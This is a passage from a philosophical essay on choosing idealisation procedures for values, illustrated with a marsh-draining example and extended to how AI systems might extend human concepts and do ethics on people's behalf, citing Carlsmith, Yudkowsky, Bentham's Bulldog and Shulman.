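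An agent could choose an idealisation procedure by her present attitudes, but these may conflict. She would also be treating her present opinions about procedures as infallible, while allowing the procedure to overturn everything else she believes. If she asks instead which procedure she would choose after idealisation, she already needs an idealisation procedure to answer. Improving the conditions doesn't settle the choice either, because there is no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of her thinking for a thousand years would be good judges, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years seem better.

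### When each procedure approves of itself

One might hope to identify a good procedure by whether the judge it produces would approve of using it. Suppose the marsh's owner cares about both birds and crops but hasn't decided how much each matters. Leaving the marsh alone is worth 10 in birds and 0 in crops, while draining it is worth 0 in birds and 10 in crops. One procedure has her spend the first year watching birds, and another has her spend it among hungry families. Under both, she eventually hears every fact and argument, but her first year has a lasting effect.

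| Procedure | Weights she ends up with | Score for leaving the marsh alone | Score for draining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds first | 0.8 on birds, 0.2 on crops | 8 | 2 |
| Families first | 0.3 on birds, 0.7 on crops | 3 | 7 |

Each of these judges would tell the agent to use her own procedure, the birds-first judge because hers leads to leaving the marsh alone and the families-first judge because hers leads to draining it. Each can also explain the other's mistake, by calling her sentimental or callous. If the agent lets its judge revise the procedure, neither judge will change it, so the designer's starting point determines the result, as it did with Demski's self-selecting packages.

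A compromise wouldn't break the tie. Suppose a third procedure gives both years equal influence, so that the owner weights birds and crops equally and favours draining half the marsh, which is worth 6 in birds and 6 in crops. She scores this plan at 6 and the other two at 5 each, so she approves of her own procedure. But the birds-first judge still prefers her own, by 8 to 6, and the families-first judge still prefers her own, by 7 to 6. All three judges therefore approve of the procedures that produced them.

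Requiring self-approval rules out some procedures. A judge who hadn't slept for a week might well say that nobody should trust a judge in that state. But Carlsmith points out that the test is too easy to pass, since brainwashing can leave its victim convinced that she now sees the truth.

Yudkowsky anticipated this in 2004, writing that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and that he wouldn't mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That seems reasonable, but it requires someone to decide what counts as nice.

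The procedures may also converge, given enough time and information. Nobody can run them long enough to find out, but even partial agreement would be useful. All three of the judges above would reject poisoning the marsh, because it would then support neither birds nor crops. An agent could refuse to do anything that nearly every reasonable idealisation rejects. This seems to me the best use of idealised judges, although it still depends on which procedures the designer considers reasonable. If she includes every kind of brainwashing, she can't expect the judges to agree on anything.

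One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested moving in small steps, starting with changes that almost anyone would trust, such as removing the risk of extinction, and letting the slightly better judges this produces choose the next change. Carlsmith agreed this was reasonable. But the reader conceded that even the early steps involve value judgements, because they can change who in a group has power over whom.

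Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are better as advisers than as authorities. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that his friend can reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure leads to it. On this view, a person partly creates her values by choosing. A designer who defines the ideal judge therefore makes some of that choice for everyone her agent affects.

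### Machines that reflect for us

The choice of procedure matters in a new way if AI systems do much of the reflecting. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that these systems will have to extend human concepts to cases people have never faced. For example, we have some idea of what counts as manipulation between two people, but less when one party can predict exactly how the other will react to every sentence. There may be no objectively correct way to extend the concept, but people may still care that an AI does it in a way they would endorse on reflection, even though they can't say what that way is and it may differ from person to person.

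Carlsmith expects advanced systems to become capable of this kind of philosophy, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. He doesn't think their concepts have to be perfect. He would rather build systems that follow instructions than ones that people trust to run the universe, and an instruction-following system only needs concepts that work in the cases it encounters.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives odds of about 60% that it is possible in principle to build a machine that gets the important questions of ethics right. In one plan they discuss, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning instead of their conclusions, and the best systems then grade the next generation. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce.

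Another plan, from Carl Shulman, is to train systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving intuitions more or less weight. The designers would test them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and trust the most accurate systems on ethics. But two systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about the marsh. In his 2021 essay, Carlsmith considers a similar idea and asks why the standards that work in physics should apply to values if there is no independent truth about values.

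Bentham's Bulldog would treat agreement between different systems as a sign that they had found the truth. Agreement would be a weaker sign if the systems had all learned from the same human writing, as it would be among advisers from the same school. The systems might also fail to agree. Bentham's Bulldog allows that the ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian.

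An AI that isn't sure what people would endorse can often ask them. But Carlsmith describes a case in which the AI wants to know whether some way of dealing with people is manipulative, and can tell that one explanation of the situation will lead them to say yes and another will lead them to say no. It can't ask them without first deciding which explanation would be manipulative.
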